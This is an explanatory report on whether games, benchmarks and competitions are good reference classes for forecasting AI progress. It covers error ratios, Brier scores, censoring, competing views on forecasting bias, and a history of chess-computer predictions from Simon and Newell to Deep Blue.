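# Games, benchmarks and competitions as reference classes for forecasting AI

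## What a reference class is and how forecast errors are measured

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how a case will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster considers similar enough to inform the forecast. In artificial intelligence (AI), people reason this way when they see that earlier milestones came sooner or later than experts expected and shift their own predicted dates to match.

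Most AI milestones with a clear outcome have a score. They are games such as chess and Go, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions on which researchers compare systems), and competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. The automation of AI research, which matters more to many forecasters, has no agreed score. The relevance of the forecasting record on chess and mathematics contests to such a target depends on which cases count as similar and what counts as an error.

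### The method and its weak point

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described forecasting from a reference class in 1979 as a way to correct over-optimistic plans. People who plan a project concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects went, so they underestimate cost and time. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives the procedure in three steps. First, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for a fair comparison. The second step is to work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed, and the third is to place the new project within that distribution. The forecaster doesn't have to guess which particular events will speed the project up or hold it back.

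Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote his own estimate but hadn't used it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

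A record of forecast errors is most useful when the errors lean in one direction, because a forecaster can then correct for the bias. Flyvbjerg argues that if bad data and bad models were the only causes of error, overruns and underruns would roughly cancel out. But transport projects cost more than forecast on average, by 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over 70 years.

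A weakness of this method is that the forecast depends on which reference class the planner chooses. A planned railway tunnel has an expected overrun of 44.7 percent if the planner classes it as a rail project and 33.8 percent if the planner classes it as a tunnel. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and usually treat it as a fault in the theory that probability is long-run frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of rival theories also have the problem, including versions of the theory that probability is a degree of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small when forecasters make many predictions at once, although they cannot settle any individual case. These tools are less useful to AI forecasters, who have relatively few resolved milestones and often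 want to predict a single event.

The choice of reference class can greatly change a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) will arrive. In work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated each calendar year of effort as a trial that might succeed, and used several reference classes to estimate the probability of success in the first trial. Varying that probability within a plausible range changed his final answer more than varying any other input. One of his classes was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Open Philanthropy's summary says he used this class to derive a probability of at least 5 percent that AGI would be developed within the first 50 years of effort, which in his model means at least 1 percent by 2036 and at least 7 percent by 2100. He gave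 this class the most weight, based on his own judgement.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that people use the reputation of reference classes to support weaker arguments. A reference class needs a decent number of cases that closely resemble the one being forecast, while a handful of loosely similar cases is an analogy. He also objects to people who notice a bias and then shift their estimate by an amount that feels right. Kahneman's curriculum expert could at least recall how long other teams had taken to write curricula. Someone who halves their estimate of the time until AI research is automated, because AI mastered a few games sooner than expected, has no comparable record to use.

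In project management too, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues still see open questions about the method's validity and limits (*Reference class forecasting*). Flyvbjerg himself concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which include AI.

### Four kinds of target

A scored milestone is a target with fixed rules and a number or verdict that shows whether a system has reached it. Games, benchmarks and competitions provide such milestones. An open-ended capability, such as doing AI research without human help, has no agreed task list, score or end point. Games, benchmarks, competitions and open-ended capabilities differ in ways that may affect a forecast.

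| Target | Who sets the tasks | Who judges | Is partial progress visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | The rules and the opponent | The rules | Yes, through ratings and results against weaker players |
| Benchmark | Researchers, in advance | An answer key or a program | Yes, as a score, until the score nears its ceiling |
| Competition | Organisers, afresh for each round | Official graders | In part: entrants earn points, but only when a round takes place |
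| Open-ended capability | Nobody in particular | Whoever makes the claim or disputes it | In pieces, with no agreed way of adding them up |

Beating a world champion and winning a gold medal are threshold events, meaning that a system either does it or does not. A benchmark score can rise gradually, and it becomes a threshold event only when a forecaster sets a cutoff, such as 90 percent. A forecaster can extrapolate a rising score, whereas a run of lost matches may look like no progress.

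How visible progress is depends partly on how answers are scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, describes research on apparent leaps in the abilities of language models. When researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong, the leaps disappeared and the underlying improvement turned out to be smooth.

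Benchmarks have the opposite problem at the top of the scale. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts score. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s.

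An open-ended target can also become more like a scored one when it is turned into a forecasting question. For example, a question about automated research is partly a benchmark question if it resolves on a test score. Forecasting platforms that ask about AGI have to write down conditions that someone can check, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

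### Three measures of error

In an invented example, a forecaster says there is an even chance that, within ten years, an AI system will solve crosswords as fast as the national champion. A system does so after six years.

The **error ratio** compares the two waits, both counted from the day of the forecast:

error ratio = actual wait ÷ forecast wait = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6

A ratio below 1 means that the milestone came early, and a ratio above 1 means that it came late. "Early" and "late" are relative to the forecast. These terms are clearer than "optimist", which could mean someone who expects AI soon or someone who expects it to go well. For Kahneman's curriculum team, the ratio is between 3.2 (eight years against a forecast of 30 months) and 5.3 (eight years against 18 months). A milestone that takes half as long as forecast and one that takes twice as long are equal and opposite misses, but their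 ratios, 0.5 and 2, average 1.25 instead of 1. It is therefore safer to summarize ratios with the median or an average of their logarithms.

The error ratio uses a single date and ignores how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, both name ten years as the even-chance date for the crossword milestone. Ada puts 80 percent of her probability between 8 and 12.5 years, and Ben puts 80 percent of his between 5 and 20. Both get an error ratio of 0.6. The **outcome percentile**, which is the place of the actual result within the forecaster's predicted distribution, separates them:

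outcome percentile = 100 × the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival within the actual wait

If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale of years, six years falls at about Ben's 17th percentile, which makes it a mild surprise. It falls at about Ada's 0.2th percentile, meaning she had given an arrival that early about one chance in 600.

The **Brier score** works on yes-or-no questions with a deadline. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

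Brier score = (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all the questions

A perfect Brier score is zero. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33. On the question "within seven years?", Ada's distribution implies about 2 percent and Ben's about 25 percent. The answer is yes, so Ada scores 0.96 and Ben 0.56. On "within ten years?" both said 50 percent and score 0.25. On "within five years?" the answer is no, and Ada, who thought it almost impossible, does slightly better than Ben, who gave it 10 percent. A Brier score therefore depends heavily on which deadlines the questioner chose, and it doesn't show whether milestones came earlier or later than forecast.

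Levermore (2023) tested whether forecasts tended to be too early or too late. He scored a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave dates for 32 tasks, and their median forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. He then rescored the forecasts with every date shifted. Making the dates 1.5 times further off gave 0.27, and making them 1.5 times nearer gave 0.29. Shifts of 1.2 times gave 0.25 and 0.24. Every shift made the score worse, so the forecasts had no large overall bias toward early or late dates. The test is coarse because Levermore rounded probabilities down. He counted a task with a 10 percent chance at three years and a 50 percent chance at ten as a 10 percent forecast.

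One result cannot prove that Ada's range was too narrow, since unlikely things do happen, but ten results are better evidence. In a hypothetical set of ten milestones, she and Ben both forecast ten years with the same ranges as before, and the actual waits are 4.5, 6, 7, 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 12, 14, 17 and 22 years. Five milestones arrive earlier than forecast and five later, and the median error ratio is exactly 1. Ben's 80 percent range contains eight of the ten waits, as an 80 percent range should, while Ada's contains four. Her ranges are much too narrow, but her medians are fine, and moving all her dates in one direction would make the medians worse.

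Old AI forecasts vary in how they express uncertainty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). A year later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider estimated that people and computers would think in partnership for 15 years, but added that it might be "10 or 500". Many forecasts had no range. Herbert Simon gave only a single figure, ten years, for a computer chess champion, and 67 computer scientists surveyed in 1972 do not seem to have been asked how confident they were. For forecasts without a range or a probability, the error ratio is the only available measure.

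### Which date counts, and which milestones are missing

The actual wait is uncertain because nobody can directly observe when a task becomes feasible. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore instead looked for public evidence that a system had done the task, allowed a year for the gap between feasibility and completion, and accepted that he was probably undercounting feasible tasks.

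Suppose a laboratory could have built the crossword system after five years, did build it after six, and announced it after six and a half. Against a ten-year forecast, the error ratio is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.65, so the milestone is early whichever date is used. Against a forecast of five and a half years, the ratio is 0.91, 1.09 or 1.18, so the choice of date decides whether the milestone was early or late. There is little choice of date for a public match but a lot for research inside a company, and Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on AI's part in AI research belong to the laboratories. They also separate the existence of a capability from its deployment and from its effects on society, which can come much later. Factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.

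The wording of a question also affects the forecast date. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median of ten years for AI to have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but when asked for the probability within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5 percent.

The final forecast error is unknown for milestones that no system has reached, a problem called censoring. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. Six of those ten had a median forecast of ten years, so their error ratios could not exceed 0.65. Tasks that will turn out to take 12 or 20 years could not yet be included to offset these low ratios. Averaging only the reached milestones will therefore make progress look faster than forecast, even if the forecasters have no bias.

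A fairer test includes every milestone whose forecast date has passed, whether or not it was achieved. In Levermore's table, eight tasks had a median forecast date within his cut-off of five and a half years. Four had been achieved and four had not, which is close to what well-calibrated medians would produce, though eight is a very small sample. Censoring can also hide late arrivals permanently. For example, the seven to ten years that Kahneman's expert remembered described only the teams that finished.

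### What the comparison has to settle

The first question is whether error ratios for games, benchmarks and competitions fall mostly on the same side of 1 after accounting for censoring. If they do, the cause may be that these targets are scored, or it may be something else they share, such as when people made the forecasts or what kind of people they were. Telling these explanations apart requires forecasts of unscored targets by the same people at the same time.

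The reason milestones come earlier than forecast matters for predicting automated AI research. If they come early because they have a score, that is a reason to doubt that an open-ended capability will come early too. A bias with another cause, such as a general tendency to underrate the pace of AI, could carry over in full. No forecast of AGI has resolved yet, so neither possibility can be checked against one. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90 percent on MMLU by a given year may be poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

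## Three views on whether scored milestones share a bias

People who have studied the forecasting record disagree about what to conclude from it. On what can be called the scoring view, AI reaches scored milestones early while its effects on real work lag. On the mixed-errors view, forecasts miss in both directions and scored milestones share no bias. The general-progress view holds that forecasters who judge AI by what it can do now underestimate it on open-ended work as well as on tests. None of them set out to compare games, benchmarks and competitions, so this report infers each view from what they wrote on other questions.

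### The scoring view

Dwarkesh Patel gives the shortest statement of the scoring view in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

On this view, someone who expects AGI soon would have an error ratio near 1 on impressive results and above 1 on useful ones. A sceptic's ratio would be below 1 on impressive results and near 1 on useful ones. Scored milestones would therefore not arrive early for every forecaster. For both groups, though, useful results would arrive later relative to their forecasts than impressive ones.

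Forecasters in a tournament on the platform Metaculus made roughly this pattern of errors, predicting too little progress on benchmarks and too much on computing power and publication counts. The analyst who found the pattern offered the scoring view only as a tentative explanation, and doubted that some of the other indicators had much to do with AI progress.

Patel expects the gap to last because of how companies train their models. They pay doctors, PhDs and other specialists to write questions and example answers, and they buy practice environments in which a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He takes this as a sign that models learn poorly on the job, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell.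 An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks this reply missed that the biologist is valuable because her employer doesn't have to build one training set for the way her lab prepares slides and another for the next small task.

His own experience supports this view. In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models, and he rated the models "5/10" at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He also rejects the explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology, arguing that they hire people all the time and that an AI system with human-level abilities should be easier to take on than a stranger.

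This makes him doubt that companies can automate AI research first and leave the learning problem to the automated researchers. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century.

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He points out that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work. People who expect such automation within a few years are therefore extrapolating from their sense of how impressive models are, and nobody knows how impressive a model must be before it can do most remote jobs. His own median estimate was about 20 years. He didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general, because a researcher's job involves a lot of messy detail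 besides writing code and interpreting experiments.

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a recorded conversation with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil explains why he expects AI to master some skills before others. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements, to go from club player to world champion at chess. Human brains don't differ in size or energy use by anything close to that, so he infers that evolution never optimized people for chess. It probably did optimize them for skills that nearly everybody has, such as handling objects or changing a plan when circumstances change, and he expects those to be harder for AI. The argument builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines.

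Chess, contest mathematics and competitive programming all have scores, but people also tend to hold contests in skills at which humans differ widely. If Erdil is right, AI might master those skills sooner than everyday ones even if nobody kept score.

Revenue is the evidence that fits the scoring view least well. Erdil says his 2023 forecasts were too late on both mathematics and the revenue of the leading AI companies, and he considers the revenue error more informative. Although revenue is a number, a company can't train a model against it the way it trains one on mathematics problems. Epoch AI found the same error in a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch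 AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast well below the result even with the correct figure.

### How a score could bring a milestone forward

A score can speed up progress without causing a forecasting error, because forecasters may allow for the extra speed. The mechanisms behind the scoring view explain earlier-than-forecast milestones only to the extent that forecasters overlook those mechanisms.

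One mechanism is optimization. A published score shows a company where it trails its competitors and gives its staff a number to raise. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, first when it announces a model, and according to Epoch AI some people have the job of raising the score on it. When a program can mark the answers, the company can also train on similar tasks. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method requires a verdict on every attempt, and nobody can supply thousands of quick verdicts on whether a research programme was worth starting.

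Some forecasters already allow for this. Several respondents to the 2025 survey expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies optimize for it. The median forecast was 88 percent, but the best score was 80.9 percent. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity exercises, because those scores might invite scrutiny. The median forecast for Cybench was 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent.

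A second mechanism comes from counting only the best result. Suppose N teams each make one independent attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^N, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success (*p*), ten attempts produce at least one success 40 percent of the time, and fifty attempts do so 92 percent of the time.

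Suppose *p* starts at 1 percent and doubles every year. A single attempt has an even chance of success after about 5.6 years. With 20 teams trying, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50 percent when *p* is 3.4 percent, after about 1.8 years. If a question resolves on the best result, a forecaster who pictures one typical system would get an error ratio of about 0.31.

Real attempts are less independent than that. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 six times on each of 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least once but only four in all six runs, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on Planned Obsolescence by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. If every run had the same independent chance of success, 14 out of 19 would imply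 a chance of about 20 percent per run, and the model would almost never solve a task all six times. It did so on four tasks, which shows that difficulty varied a lot. Repeated runs help only with tasks that a model can sometimes do. Pooling different models can also add fairly little. On SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the problems were solved by at least one of the many models that Epoch AI had run, only about six points more than the best single score.

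The score matters to this mechanism because it identifies the successful attempt. If one research idea in twenty is good, finding out which one may take longer than coming up with all twenty.

The third mechanism is the shape of the curve. Benchmark scores have a floor and a ceiling, and they often rise between them slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A logistic curve is a simple version of this S shape. If the score reaches 50 percent in year 5,

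score in year *t* = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − *t*))

This gives 0.7 percent in year 0, 1.8 in year 1, 4.7 in year 2, 11.9 in year 3, 26.9 in year 4 and 50 in year 5. The table shows how a forecaster would do by extending the past year's gain in a straight line.

| Year of forecast | Gain over past year | Target score | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 50 percent | 15.4 years | 3.0 years | 0.20 |
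| 2 | 2.9 points | 90 percent | 29.0 years | 5.2 years | 0.18 |
| 5 | 23.1 points | 90 percent | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.27 |

So with the same method on the same curve, milestones arrive much earlier than forecast if the forecaster starts near the floor, and somewhat later than forecast if the forecaster starts halfway up. Someone who knew the curve's shape could avoid both errors by plotting the logarithm of score ÷ (100 − score), which rises by exactly 1 each year on this curve. On a real benchmark, nobody knows the slope in advance, and a few points near the floor are weak evidence about it.

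Forecasters who know that the curve is S-shaped can still forecast badly. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that SWE-bench Verified, where the top score was already about 72 percent, was on the steep part of its curve and would soon approach saturation. That reasoning contributed to the forecast that overshot.

Progress can follow an S-curve without an official score. The share of a programmer's work that AI can do might also stay low for years and then climb quickly, and observers could dismiss the flat stretch in the same way. This mechanism is the most likely of those here to carry over to open-ended work.

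### The mixed-errors view

Levermore's scoring of the 2016 expert survey is good evidence against a shared bias, since moving every date earlier or later made the forecasts worse. The original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21 in one copy of his post and 0.19 in a second, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), but they beat all the shifted versions in both.

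Levermore also judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring view, because few targets have clearer rules than games. AI also gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer earlier than the experts expected. Levermore says only that the experts did fairly well overall, and that accuracy on near-term tasks may not predict accuracy on long-term ones. He doesn't conclude that scored milestones have no common bias.

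Scott Alexander's 2023 *Asterisk* essay, *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 panel with a second panel of experts surveyed in 2022. By his count, six milestones came before the first panel's median dates and six came after. For the second panel, nine came early and none late, and eight of the nine came earlier than the panel's 90 percent confidence intervals. The tasks and wording were the same for both panels, so whether a task had a score cannot explain the shift toward milestones arriving early.

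Censoring exaggerates the contrast, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the 2022 panel's median dates were all 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. But the early misses were real. An AI system beat top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 panel still expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT reached five other milestones three months after the survey, though the panel's median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

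Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's law, the observation that people tend to forecast transformative AI about 30 years away, regardless of when they make the forecast. He suspects that respondents pick a wait that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the year. Suppose people always say six years, and AI reaches the milestone in 2023. The error ratio is then 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, for those who answered in 2016, and 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, for those who answered in 2022. The real panels fell between a fixed date and a fixed wait, since the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between surveys. If Alexander is right, the direction of an error depends heavily on how long before the event people were asked.

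The bias also depends on the forecaster. Cotra scored her own 2025 forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and found that she had expected somewhat too much progress on benchmarks and far too little revenue, which she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom. She then registered forecasts for 2026, and within about two months she considered the ones on software engineering much too conservative.

Alexander warns against correcting AGI forecasts for a supposed bias. People who expect AGI sooner than the experts and people who expect it later each tend to assume that only the other side is biased. Forecasters have usually already considered their own biases, so a reader who shifts their date replaces many people's judgement of the likely errors with a quick guess. On this view, a forecast of automated AI research should have wide error bars in both directions but should not be moved earlier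 or later.

The evidence for mixed errors is weaker than it may look. Having a score could bring milestones forward modestly, and a survey of 32 tasks is too small to rule this out, because differences between tasks, panels and survey dates could hide the effect.

### The general-progress view

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses one model to forecast both tests and open-ended work. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) concerns the Automated Coder, a system so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model relates this milestone to general capability, which the group measures in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better software) or on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

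The group estimates the capability needed for an Automated Coder in three ways. The first uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when a model can complete it about half the time. The second uses how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and the third uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Only the time horizon comes from a test. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, although the group concedes that its existing views may have influenced the inputs it chose. If test scores and useful work both follow from general capability, people who underestimate that capability will forecast both too late.

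The update applies similar reasoning to research taste, the judgement of which research is worth doing. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on its tests of taste, and one of the forecasters took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too. But the tests use tasks with verifiable answers, so they are weaker evidence of taste when nobody can check the answer for years.

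The group doesn't claim that everybody underestimates AI. It estimates that its own scenario, *AI 2027*, was too fast, with actual progress running at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

Erdil himself makes the fullest case that forecasters underestimate the breadth of future AI, in an article published seven weeks before his case for multi-decade timelines. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that people who extrapolate from current systems expect future AI to be a better version of the same thing. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do at the time, and the list did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computers would do relatively well where people could specify a problem and measure success.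 Erdil considers this prediction wrong, because language models now do many tasks for which nobody could write out the procedure. He adds that clear specifications may still help for a different reason, because they make reinforcement learning easier.

His recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a somewhat better language model, but he expects AI in ten years to do many things that current systems cannot do at all. For such tasks, he prefers to reason from the computing power and data that a human brain uses. He therefore expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning sooner than at perception and movement, because evolution did not give people an especially efficient way to reason scientifically.

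Erdil's two essays are compatible. He thinks the effects of AI will arrive sooner than economists who extrapolate from chatbots expect, but later than people who predict full automation within a few years expect.

Cotra goes furthest in using an error in forecasting test results to judge a forecast about research. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and METR then estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February. She had also given a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, which others had told her seemed high. After the new result she thought it was about right. She didn't go higher, partly because research needs judgement and creativity, and AI systems still seemed worse at these than human researchers.

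### What divides the views

The table lists what each view predicts. Some of these predictions are inferred from the arguments for a view, because the people who hold it haven't made them explicitly.

| View | Games | Benchmarks | Competitions | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Early | Early | Early | On time or late |
| Mixed errors | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| General progress | Early | Early | Early | Early for people who extrapolate from current abilities |

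Game milestones that came late would count against both the scoring view and the general-progress view. People who hold these views could reply that a score attracts effort only while companies care about the game, and that an unbeaten video game may be one that nobody worked on. This reply weakens the scoring view, because it implies that the amount of effort causes early milestones and that a score is only one way to attract effort.

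Both views predict that benchmark milestones will consistently be reached earlier than forecast, so seeing this happen supports them equally. Changes in this bias over time are more informative. If forecasters stop underestimating benchmark progress once they learn to expect S-curves and heavy optimization, the earlier bias came from their methods and is a poor guide to forecasts made with better methods.

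The views disagree more sharply about cause. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that benchmark scores rise together across unrelated subjects, and offers two explanations. Companies may be working on each subject separately, for example by buying training data for each. In that case, open-ended work would lag wherever such data is hard to produce, as the scoring view expects. Or a general ability may be raising all the scores, as the general-progress view expects. The evidence so far is mixed. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which companies probably never trained them, which suggests that some of the ability is general. But an AI system that plays a long strategy board game repeatedly improves little, if at all, with practice, which fits Patel's complaint about learning on the job. It remains unclear how far training carries over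 to tasks that are hard to verify.

Two people can therefore agree about benchmarks but disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They differ mainly over how much one can learn from a benchmark score about progress towards AGI.

The remaining disagreement is about whether people can turn AI research into scored tasks. If they can, companies could train AI on research as they do on programming, and the scoring mechanisms would make AI capable of research sooner too. Cotra gives a reason to think they might. Software projects that take months often break down into pieces that take a few weeks, so agents that handle such pieces reliably might complete much longer projects. She doubts this will fully work, because cleanly dividing a six-month project could take two months.

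Epoch AI is more sceptical of existing tests. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, gives clear feedback and seldom requires work on several tasks at once, unlike research that involves millions of lines of code. More realistic tests would need expensive computing power and knowledge of work that companies keep private. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* adds that time horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude from one kind of task to another. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting job automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed, even with GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark built from realistic work tasks.

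In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking automation inside the research process, for example through the share of research spending that goes to capital. This would quantify automated research without dividing it into test questions. But the figure covers a whole organization's spending, so a training procedure could not use it to determine which of a model's attempts had succeeded.

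## Game forecasts from chess to StarCraft

People have been forecasting when computers would win at games since the 1950s, so games have the longest forecasting record in AI. Because a game also has a clear winner, games are a good place to check whether scored milestones tend to come earlier than forecast. The results are mixed. Computers took much longer to beat the world chess champion than the first forecasters expected, but less time than most later forecasters expected. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to reach milestones in several video games sooner than it did.

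### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Simon presented the forecast in a 1957 talk, and the two published it in 1958. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the talk. The error ratio is therefore 4.0, or 3.9 counting from publication.

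Simon never conceded the point. In emails collected in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called his predictions from that talk "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. His condition about the rules does give him a defence, because the international chess federation didn't let computers hold titles. By contrast, Lee Daniel Crocker argued in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997) that even Deep Blue's win didn't fulfil the forecast, since IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds of a real championship. Neither Simon's defence nor Crocker's objection implies that the milestone came early.

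The forecast may also have been about more than chess. According to a history quoted in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), young AI researchers of the period believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. If Simon and Newell shared that belief, they were partly forecasting general AI, and their error is weaker evidence about games than it seems.

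The next well-known forecast was made in August 1968, at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, the AI researcher John McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Until 1977 Levy thought no program was good enough to be worth a formal match. He won the bet in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

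Levy then renewed the bet for only five years, because he expected his own company's programs to be able to beat him soon. Nobody accepted, the Star Tribune reported. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer chess champion, by four games to nil, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. McCarthy had forecast that a program would beat Levy within ten years, but it would take at least sixteen, an error ratio above 1.6.

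Forecasters had grown more cautious by this time. At the 1982 North American championship for chess programs, participants' predictions of when a computer would become world champion ranged from five years away to never, and the most common answer was around 2000 or shortly after. Two years later, a panel of experts at a computing conference disagreed about whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him.

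The best record from this period is a survey that Levy and his co-author Monroe Newborn reported in a 1991 book. It is available secondhand in an online discussion, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993). At the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted the year a program would beat the world champion. The median was about 2000, and the mean was 2005, excluding people who answered "never". The milestone came earlier than the median forecast, with an error ratio of 0.7.

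In 1986 Levy plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985, extended the line and got 1994, which was three years too early. In Edmonton in 1989 he answered 2014, missing by seventeen years in the other direction. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later built Deep Blue, said 1994.

Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, became less accurate as he learned more. In Edmonton he had predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 2000, but by 1993 he expected it to happen between 2010 and 2020. He had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn wins some games and becomes a burden in others. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He doubted that general rules of thumb would ever get a program past players like Kasparov. Deep Blue beat Kasparov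 in 1997, largely through an enormous amount of calculation, so Hyatt had probably overestimated how much humanlike judgement a program would need.

| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| McCarthy, 1968 (beating Levy) | 10 | more than 16 | above 1.6 |
| Most common answer, 1982 | about 18 | 15 | about 0.8 |
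| Levy's graph, 1986 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| Edmonton median, 1989 | 11 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Hyatt, 1993 | 17 to 27 | 4 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
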